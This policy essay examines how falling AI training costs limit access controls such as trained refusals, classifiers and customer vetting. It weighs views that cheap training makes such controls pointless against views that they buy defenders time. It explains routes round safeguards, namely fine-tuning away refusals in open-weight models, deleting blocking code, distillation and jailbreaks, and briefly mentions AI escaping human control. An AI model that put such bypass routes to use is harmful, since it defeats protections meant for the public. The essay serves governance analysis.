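# Falling training costs and the limits of access controls on AI models

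## What training a model costs and what access controls do

Access controls on AI models are the measures a company uses to limit who can use its model and for what. A provider (a company that offers a model as a service) can train the model to refuse certain requests, check who its customers are, monitor what they do, and restrict the riskiest version to people it has vetted. These measures don't affect a group that trains a capable model itself, and more groups can afford to do that as the computing cost of reaching a given level of capability falls. Heim and Pilz conclude in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that dangerous capabilities spread even when the biggest spenders restrict access to their own models. Estimating how soon that happens requires some knowledge of how developers make a model and what the computing costs.

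### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does this with a neural network, which performs many layers of simple arithmetic using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The weights start out random, so an untrained network produces gibberish. Training adjusts them until the output is useful.

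The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training, along with the data collection that comes before them and the product-building that comes after. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict each next token in an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the weights slightly each time to make the correct token more likely. For the largest models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a broad range of facts, languages and programming but can only continue text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

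Post-training is all the training after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as exemplary answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. An answer may count as good because human raters preferred it or, in mathematics and programming, because an automatic check confirmed it. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. These learned refusals are encoded in the model's weights, so further training can undo them.

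Training leaves the developer with a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough chips to run it can use the model, study it or train it further.

Researchers gauge the effort behind a model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into the training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A short formula gives a serviceable estimate:

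**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding four. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. It leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others around it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for this that grows with the length of the text, though the term came to only about 2% of the total in the pretraining run that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives 5 to 8 as the usual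 range for the multiplier. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing models whose training compute differs by factors of ten or a hundred.

Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. From these figures, *UberWeb* (2026) calculates in a table of recent models that its training took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP (10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many parts for each token, so only the active parameters count in this calculation. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the much smaller Qwen3-8B required. Counting all 400 billion parameters would overstate the figure about thirtyfold.

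Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining, because the model has to write its practice answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about ten operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in pretraining. About two are for the forward pass that writes the token, two are for a second pass that compares it with a reference copy of the model, and six are for the learning.

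### What access controls cover

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, sells one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the general public gets Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2, which has stronger abilities in those areas, is available only to organisations that have passed a verification programme. By default, Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

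Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards around an earlier public version. The company trained the model to decline dangerous requests and searched past use for suspicious patterns. It also ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. To leave a margin for error, it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it passed blocked requests to a weaker model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses similar safeguards. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the GPT-6 Astra model also describes a broader set of refusals for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described such programmes as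 a new centre of power in the security industry, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

Users sometimes get past these controls. Anthropic wrote that probably no model can ever be fully resistant to jailbreaks, the techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Even perfect controls would only affect people who send their requests to that provider. Every layer of control depends on the weights staying on computers where the provider can inspect and stop what goes in and out.

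Within those limits, access controls are very effective. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It began restoring access only when the government relented about two weeks later. Nobody could shut off an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download, run and modify its weights. Websites that host the file can take it down, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that copies remain on other people's machines, and nobody can recall those copies or monitor their use.

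The June episode also showed that a control achieves little when the same help is available elsewhere. The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the reasoning is sound. The company used it in a proposed scale for grading jailbreaks, whose first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond widely available tools.

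### Three routes that need no provider's permission

The actor in question is a small group of up to a few dozen people with roughly $1 million to $100 million and no help from an AI company. It can rent chips, hire engineers, read published research and download what others have released. The definition excludes lone hobbyists, governments and the companies that build frontier models, which are the most capable models in existence at a given date.

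Such a group can train a model from scratch. It gathers text, pretrains and post-trains, much as a company would, and no provider can refuse it access because it uses nobody else's model. It needs large numbers of chips for weeks on end, so it depends on whoever sells or rents them. It also needs people who can run the training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, caution that compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model, because large-scale training is difficult engineering.

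A cheaper way is distillation, in which the group trains its own model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). If the teacher is a provider's model, the group needs a customer account of some kind, and the provider can look for signs of bulk copying and close the account. If the teacher is an open-weight model, nobody can do this. In either case, the teacher's developer has no control over the student once it exists. Distillation needs a teacher that already has the capability, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier.

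The third option is to adapt an open-weight model. The group downloads the weights and trains the model further, either to add a skill or to remove refusals. It can also delete the parts of the software that block harmful uses. The group depends on someone else to release the model, and that decision determines what it can start with and when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models of late 2025 less than a year behind the best closed ones.

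In practice, these routes overlap. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning generated by its large R1 model, which is both distillation and adaptation. Stealing a provider's weights would also require no permission, but that depends more on computer security than on training costs, and no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

### The compute bill

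Converting FLOP into money requires three more numbers: the chip's speed, the share of that speed a training run achieves (the utilisation), and the cost of an hour on the chip.

**compute bill = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour**

The H100, a widely used training chip from the US company Nvidia, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. No run reaches that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 396 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP then needs about 700,000 chip-hours, which cost about $1.4 million at $2 each.

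| Training compute | H100-hours | Chips needed to finish in 30 days | Compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.7 million | about 1,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | about 10,000 | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | about 100,000 | $140 million |

These illustrative prices cover only the chips for one successful run, and exclude staff, data and failed attempts. The assumptions behind them are ordinary. For example, *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) assumes 400 trillion operations a second and $2 an hour in pricing its experiments.

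On these terms a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 operations. A small group that spent its whole budget on chips could afford between 7 × 10^23 FLOP at the bottom of its budget range and 7 × 10^25 at the top. Training Qwen3-8B would cost it about $2.4 million, and training the 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* (2025) about $9.5 million. The *Apertus* model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, by a more detailed count than the six-times rule. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 became the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, and Pilz and colleagues repeat a report that it cost up to $100 million. That is several times the $14 million in the table, probably in part because OpenAI had to use older chips.

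Adapting an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch. If the group fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on a billion tokens, that takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 34 hours on one H100, and costs less than $70. This estimate doesn't show whether a billion tokens would teach the model anything dangerous, and heavy reinforcement learning costs far more. But whoever adapts a model pays only for training on the new tokens, because the original developer has already paid for training on the other 36 trillion.

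The formula comes close to the figures reported in *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of five Romanian language models. Pretraining all five took 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP and 5,682 hours of H100 time on four chips. The formula predicts about 6,400 hours, some 12% too many, because it assumes 40% utilisation and the developers got nearer 45%.

*EngGPT2* (2026) is a less comfortable case. Its developers used 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which the formula prices at about $80,000. They put the actual cost at €500,000, for 250,000 chip-hours at €2 each. The hourly price was much the same, so nearly all of the sixfold gap comes from the chips: the team had A100s, an older Nvidia model with roughly a third of the H100's speed, and averaged only 21% utilisation. (Post-training accounted for just 4,000 of the hours.)

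Utilisation is the number a newcomer is most likely to get wrong. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on large clusters of H100s, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 H100s. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $1 million at 56% and $2.7 million at EngGPT2's 21%. Utilisation can be low on newer chips too. Beam's developers used Nvidia's B300, which has a peak more than twice the H100's, and averaged 18% in pretraining, including the slow periods after restarts. That is about 405 trillion operations a second per chip, hardly better than an H100 at 40%.

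### What brings the bill down

Better algorithms reduce the FLOP a developer needs for the same result. Distillation does too, for anyone who has a teacher model, because the student learns from the teacher some of what the teacher's developer used compute to discover. Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation, but chips don't get cheaper every year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that prices for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

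Pilz and colleagues treat the first and last of these as two successive conversions. The hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, and the algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. Savings at the two steps therefore multiply. If new methods halved the FLOP that a capability needs, and new chips halved the price of a FLOP, the cost would fall to a quarter. Four such rounds would bring the cost of a $140 million model down to about half a million dollars, below the small group's range, even if no provider relaxed any controls.

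## The view that cheap training will make access controls pointless

On this view, even excellent safeguards may eventually stop restricting access to a capability, because each year more outsiders can afford to train a model that has it.

### Weapons advice at a falling price

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, the first in a series of essays by Felix Choussat, starts from two premises: AI can help people design cheap and highly lethal weapons, and the software that does this will keep getting cheaper. If both are true, the means of mass destruction will spread widely unless governments act first.

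Choussat's evidence for the falling price is that many developers matched GPT-4 during 2024. If doing so had still cost $100 million, only the handful of companies that can spend that much on one training run would have matched it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single index. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126. By the end of 2024, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had all released models that score higher. None of these companies is a small group, though, so their results are better evidence that the capability spread among AI developers than that it spread to anyone with a few million dollars.

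Choussat expects governments to lose control of models that can help with weapons, as the US government lost control of cryptography. Until the 1970s, strong encryption required specialised machines or mainframes costing millions of dollars, and the US government could decide who had it. Academic researchers then published their own methods, and by the early 1990s personal computers were fast enough to run them. Government control had collapsed by the end of the decade. Choussat considers that a good outcome, because encryption mostly protects people, but fears the same loss of control over a technology that favours attackers.

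Choussat's main worked example is an AI that could stand in for an expert biologist. Choussat assumes that training it would take 10^35 FLOP, a figure from Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated in 2023 how much compute a model would need to write scientific papers that a judge couldn't tell from a human's. Choussat predicts that a leading company could afford to train such a model by the early 2030s, and that the cost will probably fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of the 2030s.

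These figures are inconsistent. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^35 FLOP would cost about $140 quadrillion. Choussat assumes that hardware will improve about 250-fold and algorithms about 10,000-fold before both reach their limits. Those gains together would cut the cost to about $56 billion, which is some ten thousand times too high. The forecast could still come true if an expert adviser needs far less than 10^35 FLOP, and Choussat treats that number as an upper bound. But then the date depends almost entirely on how much less, and the calculation doesn't estimate that.

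### Why a fixed budget catches up

The argument so far allows the richest developers to stay ahead by producing new capabilities. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), a paper by three MIT researchers, makes the stronger claim that this lead will shrink. It compares a "meek" developer, whose budget for a training run stays at $1,000, with one whose budget starts at the same amount and grows exponentially.

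They measure performance by loss, the average penalty a model incurs for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. A lower loss is better. From earlier experiments they take a formula that relates loss, L, to training compute, C:

**L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7**

No amount of compute can get the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss shrinks by 30% each time compute grows tenfold, so each tenfold increase removes less than the one before. Gundlach and colleagues assume that $1,000 initially buys 10^20 FLOP, which leaves the loss 0.85 above the minimum. Increasing compute to 10^21 FLOP removes 0.26 of that, increasing it to 10^22 removes another 0.18, and increasing it to 10^23 removes another 0.12.

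Each year, better chips provide 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8. Both developers benefit, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year on an unchanged budget. The richer developer also raises spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. Putting these values into the formula gives the following results.

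| Year | Growing budget | Loss with growing budget | Loss with $1,000 budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| 7 | $7.4 million | 1.75 | 1.89 | 0.14 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |

By year ten the richer developer is spending 340,000 times as much as the meek one and has less than half the lead it had in year three. It is so close to the floor that it has almost nothing left to gain, while the meek developer's loss keeps coming down. The gap is widest at

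**t = ln[ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) ÷ ln(g_h × g_alg)] ÷ (0.155 × ln g_i)**

where g_h, g_alg and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. With the values above, t is about 3.3 years.

A developer with a fixed budget starts to fall behind once that budget can no longer train a leading model. GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap for a budget of that size was widest in the early to mid-2020s. If OpenAI spent about $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023, by the same reasoning a small group at the top of its budget range was furthest behind in about 2026 and should gain ground from now on.

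That date is sensitive to how quickly returns diminish. With the exponent of 0.057 from Kaplan and colleagues' older scaling law, the gap keeps widening for about ten years. The richer developer's spending matters surprisingly little, since the gap hardly changes if that spending stops growing after five years.

Gundlach and colleagues find much faster convergence for people who only want to run a model. They assume that the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they had. They also compared commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best at any price, and found that their scores on a broad knowledge test were converging quickly. But a customer who pays a provider to run a model is still subject to the provider's controls. The evidence that bears on those controls is about training, where the researchers call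 their data inconclusive. When they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap between small and large models looked constant or even growing. That is consistent with their formula, under which the gap for models of 7 billion parameters widens until about 2027, but it doesn't confirm it.

### How much ability a small gap in loss can hide

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which is easy for both models, so a small difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on elementary arithmetic, so a model that never learned the rules of arithmetic would have only a slightly higher loss but would be useless for sums. A model could likewise lack expertise in virology or in breaking into computers with little effect on its loss.

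Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the task only 12% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues applied this reasoning to scores on a general-knowledge test and found that the more steps a task has, the longer the developer that spends more keeps its advantage.

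The researchers also calculate how many tokens of human text an ideal observer needs to see to decide, with a 5% chance of error, which of two models predicts it better. The number rises as the gap between the models shrinks, and MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the research, concludes that users will find it increasingly hard to tell the models apart. With the figures in the table, however, the observer needs about 13 tokens when the gap is near its widest and only about 30, or a sentence or two, after ten years. People are much worse judges than this ideal observer, but by this measure the difference between the models remains large.

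The scaling formula also describes a model that learns to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusions hold for reinforcement learning, which lets a model practise and improve beyond what people have written. They have similar doubts about contests, in which a slightly better player may win nearly every time.

Since late 2024, leading developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models on its index and another to the record-setting models of other kinds. The reasoning line, which runs from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises 14 points a year. The other runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises 6. (These rates predate a change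 in the index's statistical method, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 2026.)

The faster rate may not apply to every skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress and found a speed-up in three, all weighted towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a machine-learning test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Even so, an index that climbs faster is hard to reconcile with a formula in which the leader's gains shrink every year.

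Faster progress at the frontier doesn't by itself leave small developers behind, since they can train reasoning models too. But scores on Epoch AI's index suggest that the gap between small models and the best ones is widening rather than closing. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, came out in June 2024 and scored 8 points below the best model at the time. Gemma 3, which is the same size, was 12 points behind in March 2025, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was 16 points behind in April 2026. This is only a rough check, because Google is not a small developer, the scores are uncertain by a few points, and size is only loosely related to training cost.

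Gemma 4 scored about the same as o1, which had been the best model in the world 16 months earlier. Frontier models had improved since then, but that would not help anyone who had hoped to restrict o1's abilities. Heim and Pilz use "access effect" for the spread of an existing capability and "performance effect" for the extra capability that the largest spenders gain. The case against access controls depends only on the access effect. At the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost $1 million in about 3.4 years, whether or not the leaders are further ahead by then.

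### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

Gundlach and colleagues see a "governance window" while a few large developers are far ahead. During this period, regulators have few companies to deal with, and those companies can learn to handle powerful models safely before everyone has them. They doubt that limits on compute will remain effective afterwards. They give the thresholds of concern as 10^26 FLOP in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union. At the rate of algorithmic progress they use, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need less than 10^25 in a little over two years. They therefore suggest that governments may have to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well, or monitor far more systems than they do now.

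Choussat wants tighter control for the same reason. Choussat expects export controls and corporate secrecy to work only for a while, because China will build its own chips and other researchers will find the same algorithms. A lasting solution would need enforcement against anyone who refuses to cooperate. Choussat thinks the most promising version may be an agreement between the United States and China to keep the most powerful systems to themselves, partly by controlling the supply of AI hardware. Washington and Moscow set a precedent when they worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite their rivalry.

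In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. They say that criminals can ignore licensing rules, and that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so governments would need increasingly draconian measures to keep the same capability restricted. They also say nonproliferation would concentrate power in a few companies, whose mistakes would then affect everyone.

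Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect much from trained refusals either, because a model asked to write a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. They would put the main defences downstream of the model, at the points an attack has to pass through. Email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, and defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

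Access controls can also block beneficial uses, a drawback separate from the difficulty of enforcing them. Thompson's slides, which share the title of the paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, list both better tools for developing countries and better tools for cybercriminals among the results of capable small models. A rule that kept such models from criminals would probably also keep them from many users in developing countries.

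*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, takes a position between these. In its economic model, more actors find a capability worth acquiring as costs fall, until governments may no longer be able to sustain enforcement. Export controls and rules for cloud companies delay that point. Sytsma proposes using the delay to build downstream safeguards around the other inputs an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models have become common.

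How well that works depends on the attack. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a government can try to control, though Choussat fears that a good enough AI adviser would help people get around such controls. An attack on software needs little more than a computer and a target, so defenders have to repair the flaws in every system that matters before attackers reach them.

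## The view that access controls buy useful time

Access controls may give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers find them. On this view, a control can be temporary, as long as it holds from the moment a large developer reaches a dangerous capability until the people at risk have prepared for its spread. This works only if the developers who restrict access generally reach the capability first and someone makes use of the delay.

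### Why leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz and colleagues explain with a simple model why large developers should usually be first. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, which produce a model with performance p:

**b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))**

Here f_h represents hardware and f_a represents algorithms. Both improve over time, so on a graph of performance against investment, the curve moves up and to the left. The leftward shift is the access effect, since a given level of performance now costs less. The upward shift is the performance effect, since a given budget now buys more performance. Because both effects come from the same improvement, an efficiency gain that helps small developers also helps large ones, as long as better performance is still possible.

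In this model, performance is a measurable quantity such as loss. A capability is a task that an AI system can do, and it may appear suddenly once performance passes a threshold. Suppose that training a system with a dangerous capability, X, costs $1 billion, training one with a worse capability, Y, costs $10 billion, and both costs fall tenfold each period. With these invented numbers, three developers on fixed budgets would fare as follows.

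| Period | Cost of X | Cost of Y | $100 million budget | $10 million budget | $1 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 billion | neither | neither | neither |
| 1 | $100 million | $1 billion | X | neither | neither |
| 2 | $10 million | $100 million | X and Y | X | neither |
| 3 | $1 million | $10 million | X and Y | X and Y | X |

The smallest developer eventually gets X, two periods after the largest. Heim and Pilz call this interval the critical period. They want leading developers to use it to test their models for dangers and warn governments about what will soon be widely available.

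The history Pilz and colleagues cite fits the model well. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also report that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months, and that the operations per dollar that chips deliver doubled about every two years. Over four years, those rates would cut the cost by factors of 40 and 4, or 160 together, which is close to the 200-fold fall in price.

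Language models followed the same pattern. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that had used more training compute than GPT-3. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4 by the time of that count.

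The biggest spenders usually develop a capability first, but there are exceptions. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. That is roughly $140 of computing at $2 per H100-hour. If a specialised biological model of that size turned out to be dangerous, there might be no critical period. A large developer can also have a dangerous capability without knowing it, in which case nobody starts preparing. Smaller developers also catch up where performance stops improving, as in the convergence model of Gundlach and colleagues.

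### Secret methods and growing budgets

Leading developers have become more secretive about their methods, so they can benefit from better algorithms before others do. The table does not account for this delay. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished methods to spread mainly when employees change jobs, someone leaks them, or outsiders discover them independently. Until a method spreads, the company that has it can build more capable models (the performance effect), but existing capabilities do not become cheaper for others to reach (the access effect).

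A small extension of the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a capability costs C dollars today with the best methods, and a small group has B dollars. Hardware and algorithms improve by yearly factors g_h and g_alg, but the group gets each algorithm s years late. It can afford the capability after

**t = [ln(C ÷ B) + s × ln g_alg] ÷ ln(g_h × g_alg)**

At the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use, the cost of reaching a given capability falls from $100 million to $1 million in 3.4 years, and each year of secrecy adds about nine months to that time. If outsiders never got a better algorithm and relied only on cheaper chips, they would need nearly 14 years. That extreme is unrealistic, since outsiders do their own research, but it shows how heavily the access effect depends on shared knowledge. Secrecy also makes the delay harder to plan around, because governments can't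 easily tell how efficient the leading developers have become.

The table also holds budgets fixed, whereas the largest developers have greatly raised theirs even as training has become cheaper. After DeepSeek's V3 model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute, many commentators predicted in early 2025 that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Epoch AI argued that they would probably buy more.

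One reason is the performance effect, in which a new method that gets more out of every operation makes a very large training run a better investment. Epoch AI expected V3's main innovations to work at larger scales too, which gave the leading developers a reason to spend more. Distillation gives them much less reason, because it mostly makes existing performance cheaper.

The other reason is that customers can substitute AI for other things, especially human labour. Suppose AI's price falls by 10% relative to everything else. If buyers increase their use of AI, relative to everything else, by more than about 11%, AI's share of total spending goes up. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution greater than one. Epoch AI thinks the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to consume more of it, is a poor guide here, although some people who expected spending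 to rise had invoked it. More efficient cars have mostly just saved fuel, and nothing in economics guarantees that AI will be different.

Spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, so efficiency gains don't necessarily reduce spending. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth, and the history of ordinary computing could support either side. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy once most buyers had what they needed. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this pattern if it can do most human work. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so hardware spending would have room to grow a hundredfold.

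If Epoch AI is right, the biggest developers will keep discovering new capabilities first, which the case for access controls depends on. But higher spending also brings those capabilities sooner, so defenders may have to prepare for several at once.

### What to do with the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that terrorists may one day use AI to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, but rejects the idea that governments should try to keep models capable of this from them indefinitely.

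Toner argues that a government can track who is building the most advanced AI by watching the largest computing clusters, because the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Stopping novices from hacking the power grid gets harder over time, because it requires restricting a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

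Nuclear controls have been difficult even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on extraordinary government measures, they have involved treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

Unlike many opponents of nonproliferation, Toner thinks a temporary delay is valuable. Toner argues that companies should keep their newest models private for a while, with equivalent open-weight models coming out months or years later. In the meantime, governments could teach operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they will soon face, and encourage security companies to build the best models into widely used defensive software. They could also prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains.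 Toner offers these as rough suggestions from a non-expert, but they show that defences need not involve AI.

The buffer begins when people can see a capability coming, so better forecasts also lengthen it by letting preparation start earlier, even if the capability spreads just as soon. Toner supports trials that measure how much a model helps people with tasks relevant to biological weapons, and judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

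Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to the point at which they interrupt an attack. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff. Avoidance could mean making the staff's contact details harder to find. Defence could mean training staff to spot fraud and letting very few of them open sensitive files. Remedy could mean keeping some false documents on the company's servers, so that a thief can't rely on what was stolen. Like the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, all of these measures work whichever model the criminal used.

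Toner doesn't claim that this will always be enough. Progress could be so fast that several new threats arrive together. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, with no buffer for that improvement. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, so it doesn't cover the danger that AI systems escape human control, which society has little experience of adapting to.

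### A head start for software defenders

Cybersecurity provided a test of this view in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, so that they could fix their own code before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the offer to about 150 more organisations in June.

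*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large US technology firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian firms that didn't. Relative to the others, the firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

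The share of disclosed vulnerabilities that were exploited fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody exploited, while the number exploited didn't change. Mosk found no evidence that publishing the extra flaws had helped attackers, which was a real risk. The result is good evidence that well-funded companies can use a head start, but it doesn't show that successful attacks became rarer. It also depends on Chinese and Russian firms being a fair guide to what the US firms would otherwise have done.

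Open-source projects, many of which have few maintainers, have had more trouble. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 of these projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may not have heard of every fix, so the true share is probably higher. But many more reports were likely to follow, because Anthropic's models had flagged nearly 38,000 possible vulnerabilities and outside security firms had checked only 6,376, of which 94% were real. According to a review by the policy group Aspen Digital, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough.

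AI can take over some of this work. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) describes a system that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system and drafted a fix for each, at a total cost of $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw. Somebody still has to test each fix, release it and get people to install it, and publishing a fix can alert attackers to the flaw. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after developers had published the fixes but before users received them.

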